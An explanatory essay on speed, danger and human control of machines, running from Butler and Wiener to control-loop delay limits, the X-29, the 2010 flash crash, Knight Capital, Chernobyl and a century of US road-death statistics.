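# Whether technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, and when people lose control of it

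## The claim that faster machines are more dangerous, and the terms it needs

People have written for more than 160 years about the idea that machines grow more dangerous as they become faster and more capable. The idea appears in a newspaper letter from 1863, the mathematics of automatic control in the 1950s, French philosophy in the 1970s, and current arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). It has always come with the worry that people will build something they cannot stop, and will find this out too late.

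Popular versions of the argument tend to conflate two claims. The danger claim is that cars, aircraft and AI systems do more harm as they become faster and more capable. The control claim is that people lose control of such systems past some point, possibly without noticing. Either claim could be true without the other. A rifle that fires faster is more dangerous even though the person holding it decides on every shot. Nobody can call back a firework rocket after launch, yet most of them hurt no one. Speed links the two claims because if a machine moves faster than people can correct it, mistakes they would once have caught cause harm.

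### Four meanings of "more dangerous"

*Danger per use* is the expected harm for each mile, flight or task. It is the sum, over all possible accidents, of each accident's probability times the harm it would do. *Total harm* is danger per use multiplied by the amount of use. The two can move in opposite directions. If engineers halve the danger of each mile and people respond by driving three times as far, total harm rises by half even though each mile is safer.

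*Worst-case harm* is the largest harm that a single failure could cause. *Bystander harm* is harm to people who did not choose to use the technology. Colin Dickey gives an example of bystander harm in his Aeon essay *A fault in our design*. In February 1853 a small, modern ship, the Charles Mallory, reached Honolulu from San Francisco in 13 days, close to the record. Until then, distance had protected Hawaii from smallpox, because the disease died out on slower ships before they reached land. The Charles Mallory was fast enough to arrive with smallpox still on board. Dickey puts the deaths at a fifth of Hawaii's population, nearly all of them people who had never set foot on the ship. Bystander harm needs its own measure because a count of wrecks and drowned passengers per voyage would have missed these deaths.

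Dickey's example of worst-case harm involves a capable machine rather than a fast one. In September 1859 the astronomer Richard Carrington observed an enormous eruption on the sun. It disturbed some telegraph wires and lit up the night sky as far south as Honolulu, but did little else. A 2008 report by the US National Research Council estimated that recovering from a repeat would take four to ten years and cost trillions of dollars, chiefly because such a storm could overheat and melt the large transformers that the electricity supply depends on. The sun is no more violent than it was in 1859, but people have since built an electrical system that serves them well almost every day and that a single storm could take away from all of them at once.

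Dickey does not conclude that technology makes life more dangerous overall. He grants that life expectancy has nearly doubled since 1850 and that cars and aircraft have become safer, as their accident rates confirm. Someone who calls modern technology safer may therefore agree on the facts with someone who calls it more dangerous, because the first is thinking of danger per use and the second of the worst case. The claim that technology is becoming more dangerous means little unless its author says which measure it uses.

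### The control loop, and control in name only

The control claim also needs the term *control loop*, the cycle in which somebody observes a system, judges its state, acts on it and observes the result. A driver catching up with a lorry repeats this cycle. She sees the gap shrink, judges that it is shrinking too fast, presses the brake, feels the car slow, and then presses harder or eases off. If she could not observe the result, she would not know whether the brake was working.

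*Effective control* is the ability to notice a harmful course and change it in time. *Nominal control* is formal authority over a system without the information, time or means to use it. Suppose a driver comes round a bend to find a wall across the road. If her brakes have failed, she lacks the means to stop. If fog hides the wall, she lacks the information. If the brakes work and the air is clear, but the wall is closer than the car's stopping distance, she lacks only time. In each case the law still regards her as the driver, but her control is nominal.

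The case in which she lacks only time also shows how a driver can lose control without noticing. There is a last point before the wall from which full braking would stop the car. Nothing on the road marks it, and the pedal feels the same on either side of it, so a driver who has not yet seen the wall passes it without alarm.

The control claim can also be read more broadly, to mean that a whole society loses control of its machines. The driver, if she survives, has effective control again on her next trip, but a society that had handed over its decisions across several generations might never regain control. The older literature moves between these two readings with little warning, and evidence that a driver can lose control is not necessarily evidence that a society can.

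### Butler's evolving machines

The broad version of the claim came first. The English writer Samuel Butler obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he first worked through the theory in an anonymous newspaper dialogue in 1862. In June 1863, under the name Cellarius, he applied it to machinery in a letter to The Press of Christchurch. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, congratulates his generation on its mechanical improvements, then turns to considerations that might "humble our pride". It treats the lever, the wedge and the screw as the primordial forms of a mechanical kind of life. Butler wrote that machines were "gaining ground on us every day", and according to John Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests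 the Darwinian rise of machines over man*, he thought they would end up enslaving people.

Butler reworked the letter into "The Book of the Machines", a chapter of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The chapter's fictional author begins with the earth when it was a hot round ball with a cooling crust. He argues that an observer who knew no physical science would have thought it impossible for anything conscious to come from it, and would have been wrong. He implies that the present dullness of machines is likewise poor evidence of what they may become.

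Butler's argument is little more than an analogy between machines and living things. The machines of 1863 did not breed. People decided which ones to build again, and could have decided otherwise. Butler also doesn't discuss speed or explain exactly how a person loses control of a particular engine. He did add one lasting idea to the claim about control, which is that people lose it gradually. If machines gain a little control every day, no one can identify the day on which people lost it.

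### Wiener's argument from time

The missing mechanism came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He set out the argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and Science printed it the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) names Butler and complains that people had dismissed his predictions. Wiener conceded that Butler's machines were far less hazardous than those of 1960, because they involved only power, while the newer ones also did some thinking and communicating.

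Wiener conceded that people may, in principle, be able to understand every element of any machine's behaviour sooner or later. But nothing guarantees that they will understand it in less time than the machine takes to act, or even within a given number of years or generations. Machines already worked much faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of tasks. They could therefore act faster than people could understand them without being more intelligent than anyone. An operator might understand what a machine had been doing only long after it had finished, when criticism would be useless. Wiener concluded that to prevent disasters, human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance. By the time a driver has reacted to what his senses tell him and stopped the car, for example, "it may already have run head on into a wall". Acting too slowly can thus nullify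 what Wiener called "effective control".

Wiener followed this argument about reaction time with one about information. He wrote that human action is feedback action, and that to avert a disaster, a person needs both a lever strong enough to change the machine's course and the knowledge of when to pull it. He compared paralysis, in which a patient cannot move, with locomotor ataxia, in which the patient's muscles and motor nerves are sound but he still cannot stand because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. The operator of a very fast machine may be like the second patient, with a working off-switch but no way of telling when to use it until it is too late.

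Learning machines made this worse, in Wiener's view. His evidence was IBM's checkers program. A simple game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to things like pieces gained and mobility, and picks the move with the highest score. A learning machine stops from time to time and uses the record of past games to calculate which weights would have correlated best with winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. He argued that this kind of programming leaves designers and operators with much less understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions, and that they need this understanding while the machine is running and they can still step in.

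Two of Wiener's examples show that he was concerned with relative speed. In the fable, the sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns. Wiener remarked that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory happens in a split second, but the bottles pile up faster than news about them reaches him. Wiener himself described the problem as two control operators working on very different time scales, whichever is faster. His argument therefore supports the claim that danger comes from a process that runs ahead of its correction, which is narrower than the claim that faster machines are more dangerous.

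Wiener therefore argued that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt once it has started should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. His most serious example was a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. If the scoring of the games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war that the country did not survive.

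In his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener connected these points to the claim about danger. He wrote that people's limited power had so far shielded them from the full effect of their folly, and that the penalties for errors of foresight would grow enormously as automation spread (quoted in Doug Hill, *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery*, 2017). In the terms set out above, this is a prediction about worst-case harm, so falling accident rates do not refute it.

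Wiener asked that understanding keep pace with performance, but safety doesn't always require this. A driver can stop a car before it hits a wall without understanding the engine. He also assumed that only a person, who reacts slowly, could stop the machine. Nor does extra time guarantee that people can prevent the harm. Dickey compares two stock-market falls. In October 1929 the heads of several large banks publicly bought shares above their price to restore confidence, which slowed the fall over five days but did not stop it. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs drove the Dow Jones index down by more than 600 points in minutes, far too fast for people to step in like that, and the index regained the loss within minutes. People had no control during the fast fall, yet it did much less damage than the slow one.

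Still, the central point does not depend on the computers of 1960. *Toward Ethical AIED (2022)*, a paper on the ethics of AI in education, briefly restates it, saying that machines keep getting faster and more accurate at specific tasks while human abilities stay roughly the same. If the machines in the loop keep getting faster and the people cannot, the gap between them widens without any other change.

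### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, answered this account of his work within months. His refutation appeared in Science on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its core. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, he argued, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. He held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

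Wiener had already rejected this sentence. His article begins with the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that was not put into it. People infer from this that humans can always intervene in a machine's operation. Samuel restated the saying but did not address the inference.

Samuel's reply is strong against part of Wiener's article. Wiener had compared capable machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, arguing that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. The comparison suggests that such a machine has purposes of its own, and Samuel could fairly say that a checkers program has none. But the argument from time does not depend on machines having purposes. The car hits the wall without having a will, and the bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he instructed it to do.

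The checkers program fits both men's descriptions. It followed rules that Samuel had written, and it made moves that he could not foresee. Samuel "put in" the rules but not the individual moves, and only the moves matter to someone who has to decide whether to intervene. An essay in Creative Computing (1977) makes the general point that it is wrong to conclude that a program can be no more intelligent than its programmer, or that the programmer can accurately predict its behaviour.

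Samuel did not change his mind. His 1962 article *Artificial Intelligence* called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an earlier and more hopeful paper of Wiener's. In the surviving drafts, Samuel (1981) still thought Wiener's fears largely unjustified, called them an "almost paranoid obsession", and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he believed computers would always be severely limited, and acknowledged that they had since outgrown the limits Wiener saw. He listed a million-fold lead in speed over the brain among their advantages. This is a stronger version of Wiener's own premise, but Samuel did not ask how it affects a person's chance of stepping in. Wiener could have agreed that the failings were man's,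 since blaming a factory owner for a bad instruction does not help him discover it any sooner.

### Virilio on accidents and speed

War led Paul Virilio, a French philosopher who died in 2018, to study speed. In *How a French philosopher's warnings about speed and power describe today's AI race* (The Conversation, 2026), Shahnaz Bashir traces this interest to September 1943, when Virilio was 11 and American bombers aiming for the port of Nantes hit the city centre and killed about 1,400 people. As a young man he photographed the bunkers of the Atlantic Wall, the German coastal fortifications that had barely slowed the Allies. He concluded that technologies of speed, such as the bomber, had defeated technologies of space, such as the wall.

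Virilio's best-known thesis is about accidents. "To invent the sailing ship or steamer is to invent the shipwreck," he wrote in *The Original Accident* (2005), and in the same way the train brought derailment and the nuclear plant meltdown. As Bashir explains it, Virilio thought the accident arrives with the invention, even if the inventor cannot see it, because people will use the invention in ways he never imagined. But Virilio also thought that people who watched carefully could contain failures. In 2002 he staged an exhibition in Paris as a trial run for a "Museum of Accidents", where visitors would see shipwrecks, air crashes and financial crashes side by side and learn to expect the next kind.

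The thesis is hard to deny, since nobody could be shipwrecked before there were ships. But it concerns kinds of accident, not their frequency or size, so it cannot establish the danger claim on any of the four measures. A new kind of accident may be rarer and milder than the old kinds it replaces. Virilio came closer to a claim about size with what he called the integral accident, a failure that happens everywhere at once because the same technology runs everywhere. He was thinking of the satellite television, internet and electronic markets of the 1990s, through which a crash in one place reached all the others. This argument is about worst-case harm, and it is the only one of his ideas that an engineer could test.

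His other theme was speed as a form of power. In *Speed and Politics* (1977) he named the study of speed dromology, from the Greek word for a racecourse. He held that each age runs at the pace of its fastest machine, and that whatever cannot keep up drops out, including law, deliberation and conscience. Karatzogianni and Robinson (2019), in *Virilio's Parting Song*, describe the cause as military, since each side has to be faster than its adversary. On Virilio's account, acceleration benefits the fastest and destroys the human-scale spans of time that everyone else lives by. Andy Owen, in *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter*, applies the same idea to military operations, where power goes to whoever moves quickest from identifying a target to hitting it.

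Wiener's article explained how a person loses control of a fast machine, but not why anyone would keep using a machine he could no longer correct. Virilio explains this by rivalry. A commander who pauses to think may lose to one who does not, so he stops pausing, and he then controls the weapon in name only, even though nothing is wrong with it. This goes too far as a law of history. Speed limits keep nearly every car below its top speed, and legislators imposed them after the kind of deliberation that Virilio thought speed had abolished. They could do so because drivers on the same road are subject to the same law, while two opposing armies are not.

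## How speed shortens the time for human correction, and what can replace it

Wiener's driver, who reacts only after the car has hit the wall, has a problem that fits into a line of algebra. Until he presses the brake, the car keeps its original speed. If v is that speed and t is his reaction time, the car covers vt metres before it starts to slow. The brakes then reduce the speed at a steady rate a, so the car needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during those seconds is v/2, which adds another v²/2a metres. The stopping distance is therefore

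d = vt + v²/2a

Doubling a car's speed doubles the distance it travels while the driver reacts and quadruples its braking distance. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, a car going 50 km/h travels about 21 metres before the brakes act and 14 metres afterwards, or 35 metres in all. At 100 km/h it travels about 42 metres before and 55 metres afterwards, or 97 metres in all.

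If a fallen tree lies 35 metres ahead, the driver stops just short of it at 50 km/h. At 60 km/h he has only 10 metres left when he starts to brake, and he hits the tree at about 42 km/h. At 100 km/h he hits it at full speed, before his foot reaches the pedal. Better brakes would not help him at that speed, because they shorten only the braking distance, and the car covers 42 metres while he reacts.

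### Speed and deaths on the road

Stopping distances alone can't predict how many people die, because most drivers never have to stop for a fallen tree. To estimate how speed affects crashes and deaths, researchers and practitioners in several countries use the power model, which Göran Nilsson set out in his 2004 thesis at Lund, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*. If the mean speed of traffic on a road changes from V₀ to V₁, the model multiplies the number of fatal crashes by (V₁/V₀)⁴. The exponent is 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone and 2 for all crashes with injuries. If traffic speeds up by 10%, the model predicts 21% more injury crashes and 46% more fatal ones. Nilsson proposed these exponents from the laws of physics and then tested them against data. The model worked for fatal crashes but underestimated the number of deaths, as one might expect if faster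 crashes also kill more people per crash.

Rune Elvik, of the Institute of Transport Economics in Oslo, has revised the model several times. In *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik (2009) gave separate versions for urban roads and for rural roads and freeways, because a change in speed has less effect in towns. The French road safety observatory, ONISR (2019), lists an exponent for fatal crashes of 2.6 on urban roads and 4.1 on rural roads and freeways. Elvik later concluded that the effect also depends on the starting speed, so a 25% cut from 100 to 75 km/h does not have the same effect as one from 20 to 15 km/h. He proposed an exponential model in which each extra kilometre per hour multiplies the number of crashes by the same factor.

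Cars protect their occupants much better now than they did when Nilsson's early data were collected, which might have weakened the relationship. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*. They collected studies with data from after 2000 in which authorities had changed a speed limit or its enforcement, reasoning that little else about a road changes when its speed limit does. The relationship was as strong as before. For deaths, a first analysis of 18 estimates gave an exponent of 4.4, and the fitted curves gave 5.5 to 6.7. The exponential model fitted about equally well, with a coefficient slightly above 0.08, so an extra 10 km/h more than doubles the number of deaths.

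I wouldn't lean on the exact exponent.

In Elvik and colleagues' results for the fastest roads, deaths nearly disappeared when traffic slowed from 125 to 95 km/h. They called these results implausible and repeated the analysis without those roads. Still, the evidence that higher speed raises danger per use when the road and cars stay the same is about as good as evidence in this field gets.

### Time margin and faults that grow

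*Time margin* is the time left before it is too late to prevent the harm, minus the time people need to notice, decide and act. Suppose the tree is 60 metres away. At 50 km/h the driver must start braking within 3.3 seconds. He needs 1.5 seconds to react, so his time margin is 1.8 seconds. At 100 km/h he must start braking within 0.2 seconds, so his margin is minus 1.3 seconds. A negative margin means he will crash even if he does everything right from then on.

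Many faults grow in proportion to their own size, as fires, infections and computer worms do at first. Suppose people can tolerate such a fault until it reaches 100 times the size at which they detected it. It reaches that size after log₂100, or about 6.6, doublings. People therefore have about 6.6 days to correct a fault that doubles daily, but only about 6.6 hours if it doubles hourly.

A response that takes a day corrects a fault that doubles daily with more than five days to spare, but it comes over 17 hours too late for a fault that doubles hourly. By then the hourly fault would have doubled 24 times, to almost 17 million times its original size, if nothing else had stopped it. Earlier detection helps little, because catching the hourly fault at half the size gives people only one more hour. For a day-long response to work, they would have to catch it when it was about 170,000 times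 smaller. Shortening the response to six hours would be enough without earlier detection.

As with Wiener's bottle factory, correction can come too late even when the process is slow. If a fault doubles every year and an institution takes seven years to respond, the fault will be 128 times as large by then.

### The delay limit

Stopping a fault once is easier than steering an unstable system continuously, because each correction in steering relies on information that is already out of date. The simplest case is proportional feedback, in which the correction is proportional to the last observed deviation:

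x′(t) = λx(t) − kx(t − τ)

Here x is the deviation from the desired state, x′ is its rate of change, λ is the rate at which the deviation grows if nobody intervenes, k is the strength of the correction, and τ is the delay.

The correction has to outpace the growth, so k must be larger than λ. But if k is too large, the correction keeps pushing after the deviation has gone, and the system swings past its target by more each time. At the upper limit for k it oscillates steadily at some frequency ω, and substituting that oscillation into the equation gives k cos ωτ = λ and k sin ωτ = ω. Dividing one by the other gives

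tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(λτ)

The left side is greater than 1 for every angle between zero and 90 degrees, so a workable range for k exists only if λτ, the growth rate times the delay, is less than 1. When λτ is 0.5, any k between λ and about 2.5λ works. At 0.9 the range shrinks to between λ and 1.17λ, and at 1 no value of k works.

To steer an exponentially growing process, rather than shut it down once, people must act with a delay shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. If the process doubles every hour, they must act on information less than 87 minutes old. A controller that predicts what happens during the delay can tolerate a longer one, but only as far as its predictions are accurate.

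### The X-29

The X-29 was a research aircraft with forward-swept wings, which Grumman built for NASA, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA. Gunter Stein (2003) discusses it in *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture. He worked for Honeywell, which supplied the aircraft's control hardware and software.

An aircraft is unstable if its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity. When the nose rises, the lift increases and pushes the nose up further. Designers sometimes choose this instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards, which wastes lift and adds weight. In some conditions the X-29's deviations grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling in about 0.12 seconds. Based on that growth alone, the delay limit is one-sixth of a second. A driver's 1.5-second reaction is nine times too slow, and even a 0.2-second reaction would be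 too late. Stein compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, which a pilot can't keep up for long without automatic help.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 100 times the detected size | Longest delay for proportional feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.6 days | 35 hours |
| 1 hour | 6.6 hours | 87 minutes |
| 0.12 seconds (X-29) | 0.8 seconds | 0.17 seconds |

Stein bases his argument on bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which a control loop responds accurately. He puts a person's bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. The X-29's was limited to about 40, because its computers updated their commands 80 times a second and its fuselage began to bend at higher frequencies. His rule of thumb is that bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate, but the X-29's was less than seven times.

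Even computer control therefore left little margin for delay. Military standards called for a phase margin of 45 degrees, a measure of how much extra lag a control loop can take before it becomes unstable. Stein calculated that the best achievable margin was about 35 degrees. Several design teams failed to find an acceptable controller, and the aircraft flew only under a special exemption. It nevertheless completed 374 test flights without incident.

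The X-29 was also more stable, and so easier to control, at supersonic speeds than at subsonic ones, because the point where lift acts moves backwards as an aircraft passes the speed of sound. Errors grew too quickly for the pilot to correct, but this was not because the aircraft was flying fast.

### Setting the limits in advance

When people can't react fast enough, engineers have them set the goal and the limits beforehand and let a faster device act on them. The governor of a steam engine is an early example. The operator chooses a running speed, and when the engine exceeds it, spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. With antilock brakes, the driver still decides when to stop, but the system releases and reapplies the pressure when a wheel begins to lock. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical commands to computers, which move the control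 surfaces. On the X-29, the pilot chose where to point the nose and the computers kept it there.

With flight-envelope protection, the computers also block commands that would take an aircraft beyond the speeds and angles at which it can fly safely. Stein explains that unstable aircraft need some limit on commands because their control surfaces can move only so far and so fast. A controller can therefore hold such an aircraft steady only against disturbances below a certain size. The Saab Gripen, about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989 after its control surfaces reached their maximum speed. Saab redesigned the control software but lost another aircraft in 1993 for similar reasons, then succeeded with a further redesign.

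When instrument readings pass a preset threshold, a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown system drives control rods into the core to stop the reaction.

With all these devices, people do their part in advance, when they have time to think, so they have to foresee what will go wrong. Wiener's advice to be quite sure of the purpose one puts into a machine therefore also applies to the limits people set on it.

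### A five-second pause

Financial markets have tested such limits at full speed. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the fall in share prices began with a sale of futures, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September by the staffs of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Donald Marron (2010) reproduces the central passage in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*.

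At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. When the same company had made an earlier sale partly by hand, taking price and time into account, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

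High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably the first buyers. But between 2:41 and 2:44 they also sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, while trading nearly 140,000. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The faster selling then raised the volume further, so the process reinforced itself like the growing faults described earlier.

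At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, called the stop logic, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that the exchange designed the stop logic to prevent an avalanche of automatic sell orders. During a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. According to the regulators' account, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and then began to recover.

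The five-second pause gave buyers time to return, although it was too short for anyone to investigate the crash and did not remove the cause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. The exchange did not need to know the cause for the pause to work. US authorities were still naming new causes five years later, when they accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash with orders he never meant to fill.

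The contract hit its low for the day just as the pause began, and that timing is most of the evidence that the pause ended the fall. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally that followed, but it owns the exchange and has an interest in the answer. The regulators' account describes the same sequence, though a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause.

The success was also limited to the futures market. While futures recovered, buyers disappeared for many individual shares. None of the existing market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large enough fall, tripped that day, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later judged that the five-second pause had worked well, but warned that it might be too short if important news broke.

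### Knight Capital

Two years later, the brokerage firm Knight Capital had set a limit but had not connected it to any system that could enforce it, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old program, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the program. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers, but not the eighth. The new software reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg, so when trading opened on 1 August, customers' orders started the old program on the eighth server. Without its counter, the program kept sending orders.

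Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. By the end, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had time to prevent this. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, a system at the firm sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

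Once the market opened, people had almost no chance to intervene in time. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit. If the whole position had built up there at an even rate, it would have passed the limit within the first second. Knight's control over this limit was nominal, in the terms used here. Knight had not linked it to any automatic stop and relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, gave no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

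The staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Switching off the router would have stopped the orders, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC wrote that without controls, speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

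### When automatic limits work

An automatic stop needs a known safe state to go to. A futures market can pause for five seconds without much harm, and Knight could have disconnected its router. An X-29 in flight has no such state, and Stein writes that if its controller fails, "you eject or you die".

Engineers then have to keep the controller running despite failures. They commonly install several copies and use the output that most of them agree on. This takes three copies to tolerate one failure and 2f + 1 to tolerate f failures. Stein puts the failure rate of even the best electronic equipment at one failure per 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours. If each copy fails once per 10,000 hours, independently of the others, the chance that two of three fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million.

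Redundant computers that check each other by voting may not fail independently. If they all run the same software, a design error appears in every copy at once, and they all vote for the same wrong answer. For this reason, the X-29 aircraft carried three analogue backups beside its three digital channels. The designers of the Airbus A320 used two brands of processor and had separate teams write the software in different languages.

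A safeguard also has to be independent of the thing it limits and of the people who may find it inconvenient. Stein gives the example of Chernobyl, where the reactor was unstable at low power because more steam strengthened the reaction, which then made more steam. Regulations forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of thermal power, but no equipment enforced this limit. On the night of the accident in April 1986, the operators let the power fall far below that level and twice disabled automatic shutdown circuits to continue a test. When the power began to surge, the control rods went in at full speed but were too slow to stop it.

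Stein estimates that the power grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, at most a third of the X-29's rate. He also argues that if the operators had been unable to switch off the automatic shutdown, it would have had time to save the plant, even late in the sequence. The X-29 flew safely for years, despite its faster instability, because its controller stayed on.

Designers also have to foresee the type of failure. The exchange had built its pause for a cascade of selling, which is what happened. Knight had a control on orders at extreme prices, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, and even a perfect price limit would have let through millions of unwanted orders at reasonable prices. Less than a year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a drill. It fixed that problem without asking what else could send out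 wrong orders.

Finally, someone has to test the limits under conditions like those in which they will be needed. Knight's review before the SEC's rule took effect mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The Gripen's second crash shows that testing can miss a problem even when engineers know roughly what they are looking for.

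### Automation and control together

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that people can hand the fast part of a task to a device without giving up control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) traces the opposite view to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer deciding everything and ignoring the person, so each step towards automation means less human control on this scale.

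Shneiderman proposes separate scales for automation and human control, and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. For example, a highly automated surgical robot lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a chapter that restates his framework, treats too much automation and too much human control as separate risks. Shneiderman's example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know about a system that could move the controls. His remedies for too much human control include ignition locks that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars.

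He makes an exception for tasks that need rapid action, such as antilock braking, airbags and pacemakers. Because people have no time to intervene in these tasks, he accepts high automation with low human control, but asks for very careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use. This exception narrows his claim and brings it close to the engineers' answer. Antilock brakes give a driver more control over whether the car stops and where it goes, even though the driver doesn't control the pressure on each wheel from one instant to the next. High automation is compatible with high human control when people control something slow enough for them and the device handles the rest.

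*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) includes time in its account of meaningful human control. It adopts a definition that requires people to be able to make informed choices early enough to influence the system. The X-29's pilot could do this for the aircraft's course, but Knight's staff could not, because the position they were watching passed its limit in about a second.

Shneiderman thinks full automation suits predictable, well-understood tasks, such as moving a lift in its shaft. For complex tasks in changing conditions, he wants high human control as well as high automation, and he places those designs at the frontier of research. Engineers find it hardest to list the possible failures in advance for these complex tasks, so automatic limits are least reliable there, even though people most want to use them there.

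## What happened to the danger of cars and aircraft

Elvik and colleagues found that faster traffic kills more people when the road and the cars stay the same, but both have changed over the past century. The claim that technology becomes more dangerous as it advances is about what happens when speeds, machines, rules and users all change together. Cars and airliners are a good test of this claim because people have counted both the deaths and the miles or flights for decades.

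### A century of American roads

The longest series is *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the US Federal Highway Administration. In 1921 Americans drove 55 billion miles and 13,253 people died on the roads, a rate of 24.08 deaths per 100 million miles. By 2024 the rate was 1.19. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That is 95% below 1921 and the second-lowest rate on record, after 1.08 in 2014.

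| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 2.6 | 1,174 | 45.33 |
| 1921 | 55 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1945 | 250 | 26,785 | 10.71 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 2014 | 3,026 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 3,132 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 3,324 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

Annual road deaths in the United States rose for about half a century while the death rate per mile fell. They peaked in 1972, when the rate had already fallen by more than four-fifths. Nearly three times as many people died in 2025 as in 1921, even though each mile was about 22 times safer, because Americans drove about 60 times as far.

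Road deaths per person in the United States have barely changed since 1921. That year, when the population was about 108 million, roughly 12 in every 100,000 Americans died on the roads. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the insurer-funded IIHS, gives a rate of 11.5 per 100,000 for 2024. Travel has become safer per mile, but Americans also travel further, which has offset most of the gain.

The rate has also risen at times. It roughly doubled between 1904 and 1909, when inexperienced drivers were taking more powerful cars onto roads made for horses. The mileage figures for those years are rough, but a rise is what we would expect if technology becomes more dangerous as it advances. The rate rose again between 1961 and 1966, and again in 2020, when the pandemic cut driving by 11% but deaths increased by 7%. The cars were the same as the year before, but traffic studies at the time reported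 more speeding and less seat belt use on the emptier roads. The rate did not return to its 2019 level until 2025.

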